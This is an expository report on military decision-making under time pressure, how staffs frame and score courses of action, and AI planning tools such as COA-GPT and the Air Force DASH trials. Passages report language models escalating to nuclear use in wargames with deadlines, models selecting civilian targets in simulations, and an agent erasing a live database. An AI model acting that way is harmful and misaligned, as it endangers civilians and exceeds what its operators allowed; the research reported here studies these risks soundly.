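*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews other effects of time pressure. People pay attention to fewer cues and consider fewer alternatives, and groups may agree on an answer too early. Expecting to be rushed can cause stress even before a deadline arrives. A commander who expects four cases in an hour might therefore hurry the first one even if the other three never come.

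People can make good decisions under time pressure. Neerincx and colleagues note that experts often develop rules of thumb that work well under uncertainty. Waiting for more information can cause needless delay. They recommend planning in advance when people should supervise or step in, especially for decisions with serious consequences, and rehearsing routines for the rest. The recommendations come from a literature review and two expert workshops, not from a test of teams that followed them.

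*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that an operator needs enough time to compare the courses of action that AI proposes. It also argues that faster decision cycles could take this time away, even if a person must still approve each decision.

### Compressed time and escalation

Some researchers worry that faster tools could turn a crisis into a war, or a conventional war into a nuclear one. In one scenario Horowitz describes, AI speeds up conventional fighting, and leaders begin to fear that they could lose before they have time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt "launch on warning", which means firing before enemy missiles land, or authorize subordinates in advance to launch. Either change would make it harder to stop a response to a false alarm. Fear of a fast attack could cause these changes even if the rival couldn't carry one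 out.

Horowitz also gives reasons for doubt. Armed forces want weapons that work and want to keep control of their nuclear weapons. Their war plans already allow for stressful decisions at short notice. He expects a country's choices to depend largely on its confidence that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Leaders who trust their submarines to survive have less reason to rush. He thinks there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the question.

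The conference abstract *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) argues that AI decision support could push nuclear decision-makers toward aggression by speeding up decisions to use force.

Experiments so far have tested only parts of these arguments. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the US research organization RAND, describes an exploratory wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The game illustrates how escalation might happen, but a single game is not enough to estimate how likely it is. It also involved machines that could act on their own rather than decision-support tools.

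CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games from 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups, gave one an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and told the other that those capabilities were unknown. Players responded to the first stage of the crisis by choosing three of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options.

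The two groups' choices didn't differ significantly, and more than 60 percent of players in each combined several types of action. CSIS takes this as evidence against the idea that AI inherently leads to escalation. But a study with 29 players could easily miss a moderate effect. The researchers also varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how much time they had to decide.

Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) reports another pair of simulations, in which a researcher named Whyte gave military and policy professionals a crisis with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool, or with AI that could make decisions itself. Participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much as people traditionally do in a crisis when it only supported them. This is some evidence that adding an AI tool doesn't automatically make people rush, although VCU's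 summary doesn't describe a test of shorter deadlines.

Evidence on how deadlines affect decisions is more direct for language models than for people. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of them with a deadline. Possible actions ranged from complete surrender, scored at −95, to full nuclear war, at 1,000. GPT-5.2's highest action in each game had a median score of 175 without a deadline, about the level of nuclear posturing, and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 percent of the others. Claude Sonnet 4's median was about 850 with or without a deadline.

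If an advisory model behaves like GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games, it might recommend harsher options to a commander who mentions that time is short. But the deadlines in those games limited the number of turns, not how long a model could reason, and a model that was losing near the final turn had little to gain from restraint. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of other features of those scenarios.

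The instructions given to a model may also affect whether it escalates. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a few runs of a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers. AI players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons once the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs can't identify the cause, and propose several hundred runs of one scenario with a single model, varying its goals and whether it chooses from a menu. Varying the number of turns as well would help show whether the deadline leads to escalation.

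## How do staff-written courses of action set the range of choice?

Even a commander with plenty of time usually chooses among plans that other people wrote. The staff can omit or reject a good plan while drafting, screening or scoring the courses of action, and the commander may never hear of it.

### Building and screening a plan

Suppose a brigade has orders to take a town by dawn. Under the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a guide for staff officers, the planners first sketch the ground, the enemy's expected plan and their own forces. They then choose the action that will accomplish the mission, in this case attacking the town, and add supporting actions such as shelling a nearby ridge. Finally, they assign units to each action, check that supplies will last, and write a short statement to go with the sketch.

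Leaders commonly ask five questions about each plan:

- Is it feasible, meaning that the unit can carry it out with the resources available?
- Is it acceptable, meaning worth the cost or risk?
- Is it suitable, meaning that it solves the problem and is legal and ethical?
- Is it distinguishable, meaning significantly different from the other plans?
- Is it complete, meaning that it covers the problem from start to finish?

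The Marine Corps applies the same five tests, according to the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) also puts the commander's guidance first, then the development, analysis and comparison of plans, and then the decision.

Waiting often fails these tests. If the mission is to take the town by dawn, waiting for a drone to look at the ridge doesn't solve the stated problem, so it isn't suitable. An order to stop the enemy from using the town would have allowed a blockade. The wording of the mission therefore affects which options are considered before the staff starts drafting courses of action.

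Distinguishability is the only test meant to keep the range wide, and the Army doesn't define how different two plans must be, so two attacks from the north along parallel roads might pass. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired Army major who has taught the process, suggests making plans differ in substance by listing the main threats to the mission and finding more than one way to counter each. For example, a unit could suppress enemy air defenses with artillery or distract their crews with a deception. Two counters to each of three threats give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations to start from, though some won't make sense.

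### Where the range narrows

The commander can narrow the range of options before the staff starts writing. In the Army's process, the commander or the lead planner can set the number and type of plans, and when time is short the commander may tell the staff which plan to develop. This avoids work on plans the commander would never accept. But the guidance comes early, when the commander may know little about the problem.

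Assumptions about the enemy narrow the range of choice further, because the staff draws each sketch against a particular enemy plan. If intelligence officers expect the defenders to hold the town, the brigade's three plans may all be ways of attacking a defended town, with no provision for the defenders slipping out to raid the brigade's supply line. The Army recommends testing plans against several enemy plans if time allows, and some headquarters have a "red team" to explore alternatives independently. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that errors made early in the process cause more trouble as planning continues.

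Planners compare the strength of the two sides to judge whether an attack is feasible. The Army's minimum ratio for a deliberate attack is 3 to 1. A plan to send six of a brigade's companies against a town held by two enemy companies meets that minimum. If the intelligence estimate rises to three enemy companies, the ratio falls to 2 to 1, below the minimum. The planners can then ask for more troops, accept more risk elsewhere or attack in stages, but they may also drop the plan.

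These ratios are rough. The U.S. Army calls comparisons of combat power "subjective at best", and The Dupuy Institute, which studies combat using historical data, notes that US doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power. By the Army's figures, a defender has a slightly better than even chance against an attacker about three times as strong, so a plan that only just meets the ratio is about as likely to fail as to succeed.

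Legal limits also rule out plans, as they should. The staff might reject a plan to shell the town center because of the danger to civilians, and a military lawyer advises the staff while it wargames the remaining plans. Earlier products, such as a terrain overlay that marks a marsh as impassable, can also rule out plans.

A staff that is short of time can examine fewer plans. In a wargame, each turn consists of an action, the enemy's reaction and a counteraction. The Army estimates that a moderately trained staff needs 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, another 30 to 45 for the first turn, and 30 for each later turn. Three plans with three turns each would take 6 to 7.5 hours. A staff with 3 hours could play four or five turns of one plan or, at its fastest, one turn of all three. A turn typically covers 6 to 8 hours of a brigade's operation, so playing one turn of each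 plan would test only how the plans begin.

The staff's experience also affects the range of choice. Splitting into teams that each write a plan is much faster than having everyone work on every plan, but the teams vary in expertise and don't know what the others are doing. *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* (Scott, 2024) describes how in battalions, where many planners are young, one officer commonly ends up doing most of the planning and concentrating on how the troops will move.

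### How weights decide a close comparison

After the wargame, staffs often put the remaining plans in a decision matrix, a table that scores each plan on several criteria. In this example, two plans each get a score from 1 to 3 for speed, risk and surprise. Higher scores are better, so a 3 for risk means low risk.

| | Speed | Risk | Surprise | Total | Total with speed doubled | Total with risk doubled |
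|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Plan B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

With equal weights the plans tie. If *s* is the weight on speed and *r* the weight on risk, A's lead over B is

(3s + r) − (s + 3r) = 2(s − r).

Plan A scores higher when speed is weighted more than risk, and plan B scores higher when risk is weighted more. The weight given to surprise doesn't affect which plan ranks first, because both plans score 2 on it.

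A staff can produce the same result without any visible weighting. For example, if it adds a fourth criterion, "tempo", and both plans get the same scores for it as for speed, the totals become 9 and 7, as if speed had counted twice. A commander who saw four equally weighted criteria might not notice the effect.

Marine Corps University's *5-13 Pos Eval Criteria*, a page from a planning course, lists 17 example evaluation criteria, from speed to political considerations. A staff that picks three of them can choose among 680 combinations before deciding how to weight them.

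It therefore matters who chooses the criteria and when. In the example in Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander names them before the wargame, which makes it harder to choose criteria that suit a favorite plan. In the Army, the staff recommends them and the commander approves them. Brender would use the biggest risks as the criteria, always weight risks to the mission above risks to the troops, and leave the exact weights to the planner. He would also exclude anything that can't be counted, such as public sentiment. Excluding it makes the scores easier to check, but a plan that turned the town's population against the brigade wouldn't lose any points for it.

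Scoring methods can also hide how much plans differ. If the staff only ranks the plans on each criterion, a plan that saves one gallon of fuel gains as much as a plan that saves one life. The U.S. Army warns of this problem with a similar example, and recommends showing commanders the raw figures and treating the matrix as the start of a conversation. A set of RAND papers that includes Davis (2002), *Synthetic Cognitive Modeling of Adversaries for Effects-Based Planning*, proposes presenting a best-case, a worst-case and a best-estimate outcome for each plan. This can show commanders that one of two plans with the same total score could end in disaster.

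### Padding the list

Some staffs write one serious plan and fill out the list with weak ones. Brender describes staffs that are used to producing the plan they were told to produce, "with two throwaways", which gives the commander three options but only one serious one.

Brender argues that when only one of the three plans is workable, the other two are wasted. If all three could work, a rejected one can become a branch plan, which the unit switches to if circumstances change. It can also serve as a deception, because an enemy is more likely to believe a plan that could have worked.

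Throwaways can also change the choice between the serious plans, even if the commander never considers them. One of the Army's scoring methods gives 0 to the worst plan on each criterion, 100 to the best, and a proportional score to any in between. Suppose plan A would take the town in 10 hours with 40 casualties, and plan B in 14 hours with 30 casualties. Each is best on one criterion and worst on the other, so they tie at 100. Now the staff adds a third plan that is worse than both of them on both criteria:

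| Third plan | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Slow: 30 hours, 42 casualties | 117 | 180 |
| Costly: 15 hours, 100 casualties | 186 | 120 |

The slow plan stretches the time scale, which makes A's four-hour advantage look small, so B wins. The high-casualty plan stretches the casualty scale, which makes B's advantage there look small, so A wins. A staff could change the winner this way by accident. Fixing both ends of each scale before writing any plans would prevent this, for example by scoring the latest acceptable time as 0.

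### Do decoys sway military choices?

Weak alternatives might also influence a commander who never looks at a matrix. Adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular, which psychologists call the attraction effect or decoy effect. The National Academies describe a well-known example in which nobody chose a print-only magazine subscription, but offering it changed how people chose between the other two subscriptions.

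The decoy effect doesn't always appear. In the experiment on risky choices in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020), people showed no decoy effect but clearly favored whichever option was the default. If commanders behave the same way, presenting a plan as the one already under way might influence them more than listing it alongside weak plans.

In *Elicitation of Cognitive Biases in Military Decision-Making Contexts*, Livingston, Decker and colleagues looked for three such biases at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Their counts imply about 64 participants, though they don't report the number or say whether any were officers.

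In one question on the attraction effect, people were asked to choose among three computer networks. The first was slow but secure, and the second was faster but less secure. The third was slightly slower and slightly less secure than the second, so nobody had a reason to choose it. The researchers also tested the compromise effect, a preference for the middle option, and zero-risk bias, a preference for removing one risk completely even if the total harm is greater. In a question about zero-risk bias, a sandstorm threatened tanks at two bases. Two options would each lose 10 tanks in total. The third would protect one base completely but lose 12 tanks at the other.

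Half of each set of questions came with graphs, which made no significant difference to any of the three biases. Participants who disliked the graphs made the choice that suggests an attraction effect 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who were neutral and 74 percent for those who liked them. For the compromise effect, participants reported looking for a balance or a middle option about a third of the time. Those who more often gave intuitive but wrong answers on a short reasoning test were more likely to choose the zero-risk option.

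These results are weak evidence that decoys work on military decisions. The researchers don't describe a version of the questions without the decoy, so it isn't clear how many people would have chosen the favored option anyway. People who ignored the decoy and chose at random between the other two would have picked it half the time. The researchers also conclude in their slides that choices suggesting the biases were not a majority, which seems inconsistent with rates of 61 to 74 percent. Some of the questions weren't military, including one about hiring buses. A commander might also have a good reason to keep one base at full strength, even if it meant giving up two more tanks.

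Livingston and colleagues varied the graphs but report no test of different wording. The response-manager experiment with Navy officers is more relevant to military practice. In that experiment, leaving responses off the list had more effect than marking some as recommended.

### Judging one plan at a time

Experienced people often don't compare options. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents and found that the commanders had considered only one option at a time in most of their decisions. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, explains this with the recognition-primed decision model.

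In this model, a person first recognizes a situation as a familiar type. From this, they know which details to watch, what to expect, which goals are realistic and what action usually works. They imagine carrying out that action and do it if it seems to work. If it would nearly work, they change it, and if it would fail, they consider the next action that comes to mind.

Suppose a company comes under fire from a ridge. Its commander recognizes a small force trying to delay the advance, expects it to withdraw soon, and thinks of pinning it down while a platoon goes around to the left. The commander imagines the move, remembers a stream that would slow the vehicles, and sends the platoon to the right instead. If the enemy then brings up reinforcements, the situation isn't what it seemed and the commander has to reassess it.

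A person who stops at the first workable action may never think of a better one. This method depends on the first idea usually being good, which takes experience with similar situations.

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, used this research to design the Navy's air-defense prototype. They also describe how people in confusing situations build a story that explains the evidence, then choose an action that fits it. An officer who has decided that an aircraft is an attacking fighter will mostly think of ways to stop it. Hutchins and colleagues accept that formal comparison may suit inexperienced people doing something new, but consider it unrealistic for experienced crews with little time.

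Klein and John Schmitt, a former Marine officer, turned the model into a planning method. The commander chooses a preferred concept early, and the staff develops and wargames that one instead of writing three. *The Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Ross, Klein, Thunholm and colleagues, 2004) reports that, in a comparison with Swedish Army planners, the method was about 20 percent faster than formal planning and produced plans that were somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation. This is encouraging, but the method's developers were among those reporting it, and a plan that is bold on paper might still fail in battle.

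### The case for comparing plans

Critics of formal planning think much of it is for show. Roth, a Norwegian naval officer, quotes a comparison of corporate planning to "a ritual rain dance", which has no effect on the weather. Similarly, a matrix that a staff fills in after the commander has decided has no effect on the decision.

People tend to trust their own judgment too much, which is a strong reason to compare plans anyway. Researchers can check for this overconfidence by comparing many estimates with what happened. If generals give many attacks a 70 percent chance of success, about 70 percent of them should succeed. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on the judgments of about 2,000 national security officials and finds their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident".

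Overconfidence is a particular problem for someone who considers one plan at a time. Suppose a commander accepts the first plan that seems to have at least an 80 percent chance of success, but overestimates every plan's chance by 20 percentage points. The commander will accept a first plan whose real chance is 60 percent, and may never hear about a second plan whose real chance is 75 percent.

According to ScienceBlog, Friedman, who conducted the study, argues that organizations need procedures to counteract such errors, but warns that some group procedures could make them worse through groupthink. A staff that knows which plan its commander wants could easily score all three plans in its favor.

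Even expert chess players choose better moves when they think longer. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave players problems with a clear best move and used chess software to score the move each player preferred at the start and end of deliberation. Experts and less skilled players both improved, on easy and hard problems alike. Unlike commanders, though, chess players can see the whole board and play by fixed rules. The study doesn't show that filling in a matrix is a good way to spend the extra time.

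A written comparison also lets other people find mistakes. An officer who disagrees with a weight can point to it, which is harder with a commander's feel for the situation. For a young battalion staff with little experience, this check may be more useful than a faster method. Staffs can combine the two approaches by developing the commander's preferred plan and one serious rival, though neither the Swedish experiment nor the chess study tested this combination.

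### Options for a president

Senior officers also write options for political leaders, who usually know less about military operations than commanders do and depend more on the options they are given. In *Obama's Wars* (2010), the journalist Bob Woodward describes this process in 2009, when President Barack Obama was deciding how many more troops to send to Afghanistan.

General McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, offered three main options. Obama could send about 10,000 more troops, mostly to train Afghan forces, or he could send 40,000 or 85,000. The senior military leaders favored 40,000 and didn't expect him to choose 85,000, which would have been very hard to supply. By November 11, the list had four options, including one of 20,000 and one of 30,000 to 35,000. Obama complained that he really had only one option, because two of the four weren't realistic and the other two were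 nearly the same.

The 20,000-troop option almost didn't reach President Obama. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had worked on it with Vice President Joe Biden's support. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman, opposed sending it to the White House, and Obama had to ask for it.

Obama approved 30,000 troops, with withdrawals to begin in July 2011. He changed the plan, so the list of options didn't fully determine his choice. His number was halfway between the 20,000 he had needed to ask for and the 40,000 the senior military leaders favored. Someone trying to exploit the compromise effect would place 40,000 between a small option and a huge one, but that doesn't prove anyone intended it. The officers believed that a smaller force would fail, and Robert Gates, the defense secretary at the time, denied in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that they had coordinated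 to trap the president.

Political leaders also have to defend their choices in public. Delaney and Slovic discuss the "prominence effect", a tendency to choose the option that is easier to defend when the options are hard to compare in numbers. They consider whether it helps explain US decisions not to use force to stop humanitarian crises. In 2009 the effect could have favored approving the field commander's request, since a president who rejects such a request may have to answer for any defeat that follows.

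The edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* that replaced the 2011 one requires major commands to provide "multiple feasible options" for decisions by the chairman and the defense secretary. The list of November 11 had four options, but two were only 5,000 to 10,000 troops apart, so a reader would have had to compare the options, not just count them, to see Obama's problem.

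## What changes when software proposes the options?

Software can put a finished plan on the screen before any officer has studied the ground, the enemy or the unit's supplies. Some of the best evidence on how this affects people's choices comes from airline pilots, who often have to reroute in flight when the weather changes.

### Three versions of a flight planner

Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four cases in which bad weather lay across the planned route. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration paid for the study. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning program:

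- With the sketching version, pilots drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- With the constraint version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a route of its own at the start. This route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

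The hardest case was a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, through scattered thunderstorms. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily merge. It ignored that risk because it treated the forecast as certain. A western route was clearly better, and the researchers had chosen the case because the computer's suggestion was poor.

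In an easier case, the flight was from Oakland, California, to Joliet, Illinois, and pilots could go north or south around a line of storms. The routes were about equally long, but the southern one had headwinds, used about 3 percent more fuel, and took about 8 minutes longer.

| Pilots, out of 10 | Sketching | Constraint | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard case: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
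| Hard case: explored more than one direction in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Easier case: chose the slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Easier case: explored more than one direction in detail | 8 | 5 | 4 |

In the hard case, four pilots chose the poor eastern route with the automatic version, and one did with the sketching version. With groups this small, the gap could easily be chance. If five of the twenty pilots would have chosen that route with either version, random assignment alone would divide them at least this unevenly about 30 percent of the time. The differences in route choice in the easier case and in how widely pilots searched in the hard case were statistically significant.

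### How an early suggestion affects the choice

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one direction, a higher number than in either other group, so those who accepted the poor route hadn't simply obeyed the computer. Smith and colleagues asked pilots to think aloud, and the pilots' comments suggest a more complicated explanation than too much trust.

Several pilots saw the eastern suggestion, worked out a western route, and checked the western route for turbulence. They rejected that route because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They then accepted the eastern route without asking what would happen if the storms beside it moved. The turbulence check favored the eastern route because the computer had built it to avoid all forecast turbulence. One of these pilots told the researchers afterward that he would prefer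 to go west.

A flight east from Portland, Oregon, shows why drawing a route can make people more careful. The sensible choice was to pass north of a line of storms. The ten pilots with the sketching version had to decide at one waypoint whether to keep going or start turning south, so they looked closely at the map. They saw that the shorter turn passed near the forecast storm and considered that the forecast might be wrong. Six chose a wider path, and only two chose the route the computer suggested to the other groups. Most pilots in those groups looked at the finished route on a national map and decided it was fine.

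The suggestion also narrowed the search in the Portland case. Four of the ten pilots with the sketching version explored routes on both sides of the storm in detail, compared with none of the other twenty. But all the routes they chose were acceptable, so their extra care didn't produce a clearly better result.

Without a suggestion, pilots made different mistakes. In the Oakland case, three pilots with the sketching version never opened the wind map, so they didn't know about the headwinds to the south. In the hard case, one flew east around the entire storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. The one pilot with the sketching version who chose the poor eastern route built it one waypoint at a time and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole.

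The computer was better at searching many routes, but pilots who had to draw their own were more likely to notice how a route could go wrong. A military staff might face the same trade-off, though several officers normally examine a plan and could catch more errors. An enemy, unlike a storm, can also learn what the software tends to suggest and prepare for it.

### How a language model drafts a plan

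The flight planner searched a fixed network of airways. A language model can write a plan from a description in ordinary language, which makes it useful for many more kinds of problem. An early military example is COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, developed at the US Army's research laboratory using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers give the model standing instructions. These include short extracts from military doctrine and a list of the commands it may give to units.
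2. A user adds the mission, a description of the terrain, and the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit.
3. The model writes a plan with a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit.
4. The user sees the plan as arrows on a map, types corrections, and gets a revised version.

The first draft takes seconds, and a final version takes a few minutes. The instructions also require the model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five tests that Army staffs use. But the model is explaining its own plans, and Goecks and Waytowich describe no separate check that the plans really differ.

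The instructions also limit the options. COA-GPT could order a unit to move to a point and fight whatever it met, or to attack a particular enemy unit, but it had no command for waiting or observing.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. A friendly force had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy and take an objective. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. The prompt asked for one plan at a time, so the test can't show how much the options would differ if the system proposed a set.

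On average, COA-GPT's plans scored higher than those of earlier AI systems. After two rounds of human corrections, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. The corrections were scripted, and the second specified where most of the force should go and what it should attack, so the person who wrote the script contributed a good deal to the final plan.

COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the human expert and the earlier AI systems. This is probably in part because its units followed their opening commands for the whole battle, while the human and the earlier systems could adjust theirs along the way. The scoring added 10 points when a unit crossed a bridge and 10 when it destroyed an enemy unit, and subtracted 10 when the enemy destroyed it. A unit that crossed a bridge and destroyed an enemy unit before being lost therefore still added 10 points, while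 one that stayed safely behind added none.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) uses COA-GPT to warn against relying on such numbers. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, compares this reliance to the Pentagon's practice of measuring progress in the Vietnam War by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts, which were also a poor measure of the enemy's determination to keep fighting. A score can still help discard plans that fail badly. But software that generates thousands of plans needs some automatic way to rank them, so the top-ranked options are likely to lack whatever the score leaves out.

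### Planning agents in 2026

Newer tools use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps for a user, such as searching databases, running calculations and drafting a document. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports that soldiers tried a new version of COA-GPT in a large exercise in California that July. Leaders at different levels could direct its agents by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory still lists basic questions for future work, including how generative AI changes the staff's responsibilities and which skills planners will need.

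In June 2026, the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, launched Agent Network, which serves its Pacific, Southern and European commands. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options "within seconds". Commanders still make every decision, and the network does not select or strike targets by itself.

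An agent that scans continuously can present an option before the commander has asked a question, just as the automatic version of the flight planner showed its route before the pilot had studied the weather. It may also find a target or threat that a busy staff would have missed, as the computer found the better route from Oakland.

Opinions differ on how ready these agents are. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes a technology executive, Vishal Sikka, who argues that some tasks need more computation than a language model can perform. But an agent can pass a difficult calculation to other software, so this limit may not apply to the whole system. Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, told Defense One that agents had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also described one that erased a company's live database.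 A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the program expected governing all the department's agents to be nearly impossible.

CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, which the Pentagon's AI office funded, argues that smaller, faster staffs using agents produce better options sooner than large traditional staffs. Another favorable claim concerns Thunderforge, a program that brings planning agents to the Pacific and European commands. A news item reposted in *Media Monitor* (2026) cites independent testing in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with results at least as good as those of control groups. But the item promotes an e-book by Scale AI, which sells planning software, and does not name the testing organization or give the number of teams.

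*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the step before a staff writes any plans. Most of the researchers are also from Scale AI. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good analysis. The best model met 62 percent of the requirements.

The models did best on requirements that drew on facts in a single document, meeting 58 percent of them. They met 33 percent of those that called for an inference. About 60 percent of their failures were omissions. In one crisis, the documents named seven partner governments, but a model's brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". Planners would have needed the names, but the brief contained no false statement that a reader might catch.

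Models were weakest at identifying the information a commander needs before deciding (31 percent) and the points at which a decision will be due (38 percent). Both are closely related to urgency, because a commander can't tell from a plan without decision points that a choice is coming.

These scores don't show that people would do better. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no analyses written by human staffs to compare with, since a planning team would need a week or more to write each one. They also limited the models to 3,000 words, and scores rose without the limit. Another AI model graded the analyses. It agreed only moderately with expert planners, about as well as they agreed with each other.

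The choice of model can also affect which options appear. In simulations for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per run, while Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Newer models have replaced both, but a headquarters that changes models could see a similar shift in the options it receives, even if its orders and data stay the same.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

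In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), that compared planning software with people. At each event, software companies and an Air Force team had about two weeks to build tools for officers who direct aircraft and weapons in battle.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account of the first trial, describes tools that worked out which actions, from attack to rescue, were possible and allowed in response to something on the battlefield. Crews worked first without the tools and then with them on similar scenarios, and they decided about seven times as fast with the tools. The software produced three times as many valid solutions, at about the same error rate as people. Practice may explain some of the gain in speed, because every crew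 used the tools second.

In DASH 2, the task was to match weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software took less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. The software was about as accurate as people. One change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

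Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force, who took part, gave more modest figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled the software producing ten options in about 8 seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. He also said the software's options weren't always workable, and described it proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather.

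If software proposes 300 options and 70 percent are valid, an officer who spends one minute on each needs five hours to find the 90 that are not. In practice, the officer would check only the few ranked highest, so the software's ranking would effectively determine which options anyone considers.

DASH 3, whose results have attracted the most attention, required complete courses of action. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their options were valid, while the software took less than a minute and 97 percent of the best tool's options were valid. A commander who couldn't tell good plans from bad ones and picked at random would be about twice as likely to get a workable plan from the best tool as from people.

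The study compared the best tool with typical human performance. Picking the best of several results overstates how good that tool is, because the top scorer is often partly lucky. If seven tools each produce valid plans 80 percent of the time, and judges score 20 plans from each, there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one tool will score 90 percent or higher. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 percent, but the average of all the tools would be a fairer comparison.

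Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand, on unclassified systems they didn't normally use, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The company behind the best tool, by contrast, had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance so its software could use them.

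Some of these differences would also exist in a real war. People face unfamiliar problems and forget what they have read, which is why software that retains everything is useful. But the crews would probably have done better than 48 percent on routine tasks with their own equipment.

The Air Force itself judged which plans were valid. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or how serious an error had to be to make a plan invalid. The severity matters because an unnecessary refueling stop is much less dangerous than a route through enemy air defenses.

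DASH 3 also doesn't show whether the developers had fixed the kind of weather error that Claude described. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organizers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI output), but he considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use. The task was also only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force could carry out.

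The published results cover speed, the number of options and their validity, but not whether commanders chose better plans with the software than without it. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Starting from such a draft could save a staff a lot of work, but it could also encourage them to correct details in a plan whose basic idea they would have rejected if they had started from scratch.

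### Many plans, few ideas

A long list of plans may contain very few different ideas. Suppose software produces 300 plans for a brigade to cross a river. Of these, 290 cross at the northern bridge, with small differences in timing and artillery support, and 10 use boats farther south.

One way to measure this borrows from ecology, where researchers use it to describe how many species an area effectively has. If p is the share of plans of each type, the entropy is

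H = −Σ p ln p,

where Σ means adding up the results for every type. The effective number of types is e^H. With shares of 290/300 and 10/300,

H = −(0.967 ln 0.967 + 0.033 ln 0.033) ≈ 0.146, and e^0.146 ≈ 1.16.

By this measure, the 300 plans contain little more variety than a single plan. Three staff plans of three different types score 3. Staff plans don't always differ that much, and if two of the three involve attacks along parallel roads and count as one type, the score falls to about 1.89.

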